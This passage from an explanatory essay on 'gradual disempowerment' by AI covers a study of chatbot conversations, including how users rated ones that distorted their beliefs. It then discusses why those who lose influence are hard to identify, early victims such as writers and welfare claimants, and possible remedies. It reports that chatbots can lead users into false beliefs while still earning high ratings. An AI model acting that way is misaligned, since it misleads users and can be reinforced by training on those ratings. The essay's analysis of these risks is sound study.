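Sharma and colleagues examined how users rated such conversations in a separate sample of more than 500,000 that had been marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, and for those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average only where there were signs of distorted actions or value judgements, which often included an expression of regret. People who rate a harmful conversation highly are unlikely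 to report it, and a company that trains its chatbot on those ratings could make the problem worse.

Problematic conversations also became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. That could reflect changes in the chatbot, its users, or which users leave ratings.

The researchers warn against treating these rates as precise, although the larger model's ratings were usually within one level of a human judge's on a four-level scale. They saw only single conversations, so they would miss someone who regretted a decision and never told the chatbot. The results may not apply to other companies' products. The first two authors worked for Anthropic when they wrote the paper, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the study is not an independent check on either the product or the hypothesis.

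Sharma and colleagues also measure something different from the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Someone can lose all influence over her government while holding accurate beliefs and acting on her own values. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the problems they measured. They suggest that work could connect the two, because teams of people and chatbots might outperform people working alone but produce results that express human values less well. Their analysis of conversations does not test whether this is happening.

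### Why victims may be hard to name

People may become richer as they lose influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment". Incomes rise, public services improve and crime falls, while people make a shrinking share of the decisions. A man whose income doubles while his vote loses influence may reasonably deny that anyone has harmed him.

He may even be right, since people can delegate a decision without losing control of it. A shareholder who hires a manager, for example, can usually replace her. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that permanent disempowerment can coexist with material prosperity, but that delegation amounts to permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost any realistic way of taking their influence back. That loss could be hard to discover in advance, because a prosperous population has little reason to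 try to take its influence back.

Many people may also welcome each step, and with good reason. Suppose each of ten million citizens can gain €100 by letting an AI system handle something she used to do herself, and each time anyone does so, all ten million lose €0.00002 worth of influence. One decision costs everyone together

10,000,000 × €0.00002 = €200,

but the person who makes it bears almost none of that. If everyone accepts the offer, each gains €100 and loses €200. Everyone ends up €100 worse off, although each choice was good for the person who made it.

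There is no agreed way to value influence, and the real losses could be larger or smaller than the gains. But the example shows why people can consent to each step without consenting to the outcome. Blame is also hard to assign, because each victim has done to the others what they did to her. The postmasters could eventually blame the Post Office, but ten million people who chose a convenient service can mostly blame one another. They might still fairly blame the companies that sold it, if those companies foresaw the result and hid it, as tobacco companies hid the harms of smoking.

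People may also lack a baseline for judging what they have lost, and anyone born after the change would have no earlier influence to remember. Epidemiologists can compare smokers with non-smokers, and climate scientists can model a world without emissions, but Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many institutions have no outside reference point for measuring how well they serve people. They propose tracking AI's share of the economy and of major company decisions, and how much of what people read and watch comes from other people. These measures could show that human influence was falling, but not which people had lost it or whether they were worse off.

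Jedlička's point about countries adopting AI at different speeds suggests a partial solution. If one country automated its public services much faster than a similar neighbour, researchers could compare how well each government responded to its citizens. The comparison would be imperfect because competition from the faster country could weaken people's influence in the slower one too.

These difficulties would disappear in the most extreme scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, some people could no longer afford food or heating, and these victims would be easy to identify. By then, however, they might have little power left to change anything.

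### Displaced workers, artists and benefit claimants as early victims

The contrary view is that a general loss of influence would hurt particular people first. An experienced translator whose clients switch to software knows what happened to her, even if a rejected applicant doesn't. American film and television writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it. Jedlička counts their strike among the early signs of resistance. The people wrongly accused by Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS system were also identifiable, with case files and exact sums to dispute.

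These people could represent everyone else, as flight attendants did for others who breathed tobacco smoke. But they may not be recognised early. The victims of faulty government software waited between two and 20 years for officials to admit a mistake, and those systems were far simpler than today's AI.

Recognition could also lead to a remedy that helps the early victims but does not reduce the general loss of human influence. If each missing job in the hiring example paid $40,000 a year, the firm could pay every rejected applicant 16% of that, about $6,400, which would cover all the lost wages without anyone having to identify the 19. The firm would still employ 19 fewer people who could go on strike, question an instruction or report wrongdoing.

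| Early victims | Possible remedy | Effect on human influence |
|---|---|---|
| Young applicants | Cash or a guaranteed income | Employers still need fewer people |
| Writers and artists | Payment when AI companies use their work | AI may still produce more of the culture |
| Writers and artists | Limits on replacing them with AI | Keeps people in the work, wherever the limits apply |
| Benefit claimants | Refunds and more accurate software | Officials may decide even fewer cases |
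| Benefit claimants | A right to have an official reconsider the case | Keeps some human judgement |

The problem is clearest when the software is accurate. If a benefits agency installed a system that never miscalculated, it would address every complaint that Robodebt's victims made. Claimants would be much better off, and the agency would have a stronger case for removing the remaining officials.

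Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that if a government taxes AI companies and supports people who have lost their jobs, it prevents hardship but leaves those people dependent on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. This seems too pessimistic where elections still work, since people with a guaranteed income keep their votes and may have more time for politics. The argument is stronger where governments already ignore elections or don't hold them.

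Smoking bans on planes protected passengers as well as cabin crew by removing smoke from the air they shared. Early victims of AI can similarly represent everyone else's interests only if they ask for a remedy that keeps people involved in decisions. Many will understandably prefer money, especially if they need it for rent.

People who want more than money may also have limited time to get it. The writers were able to win limits on AI because studios still needed their scripts and lost income during the strike. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked as much, a later strike would cost the studios much less.
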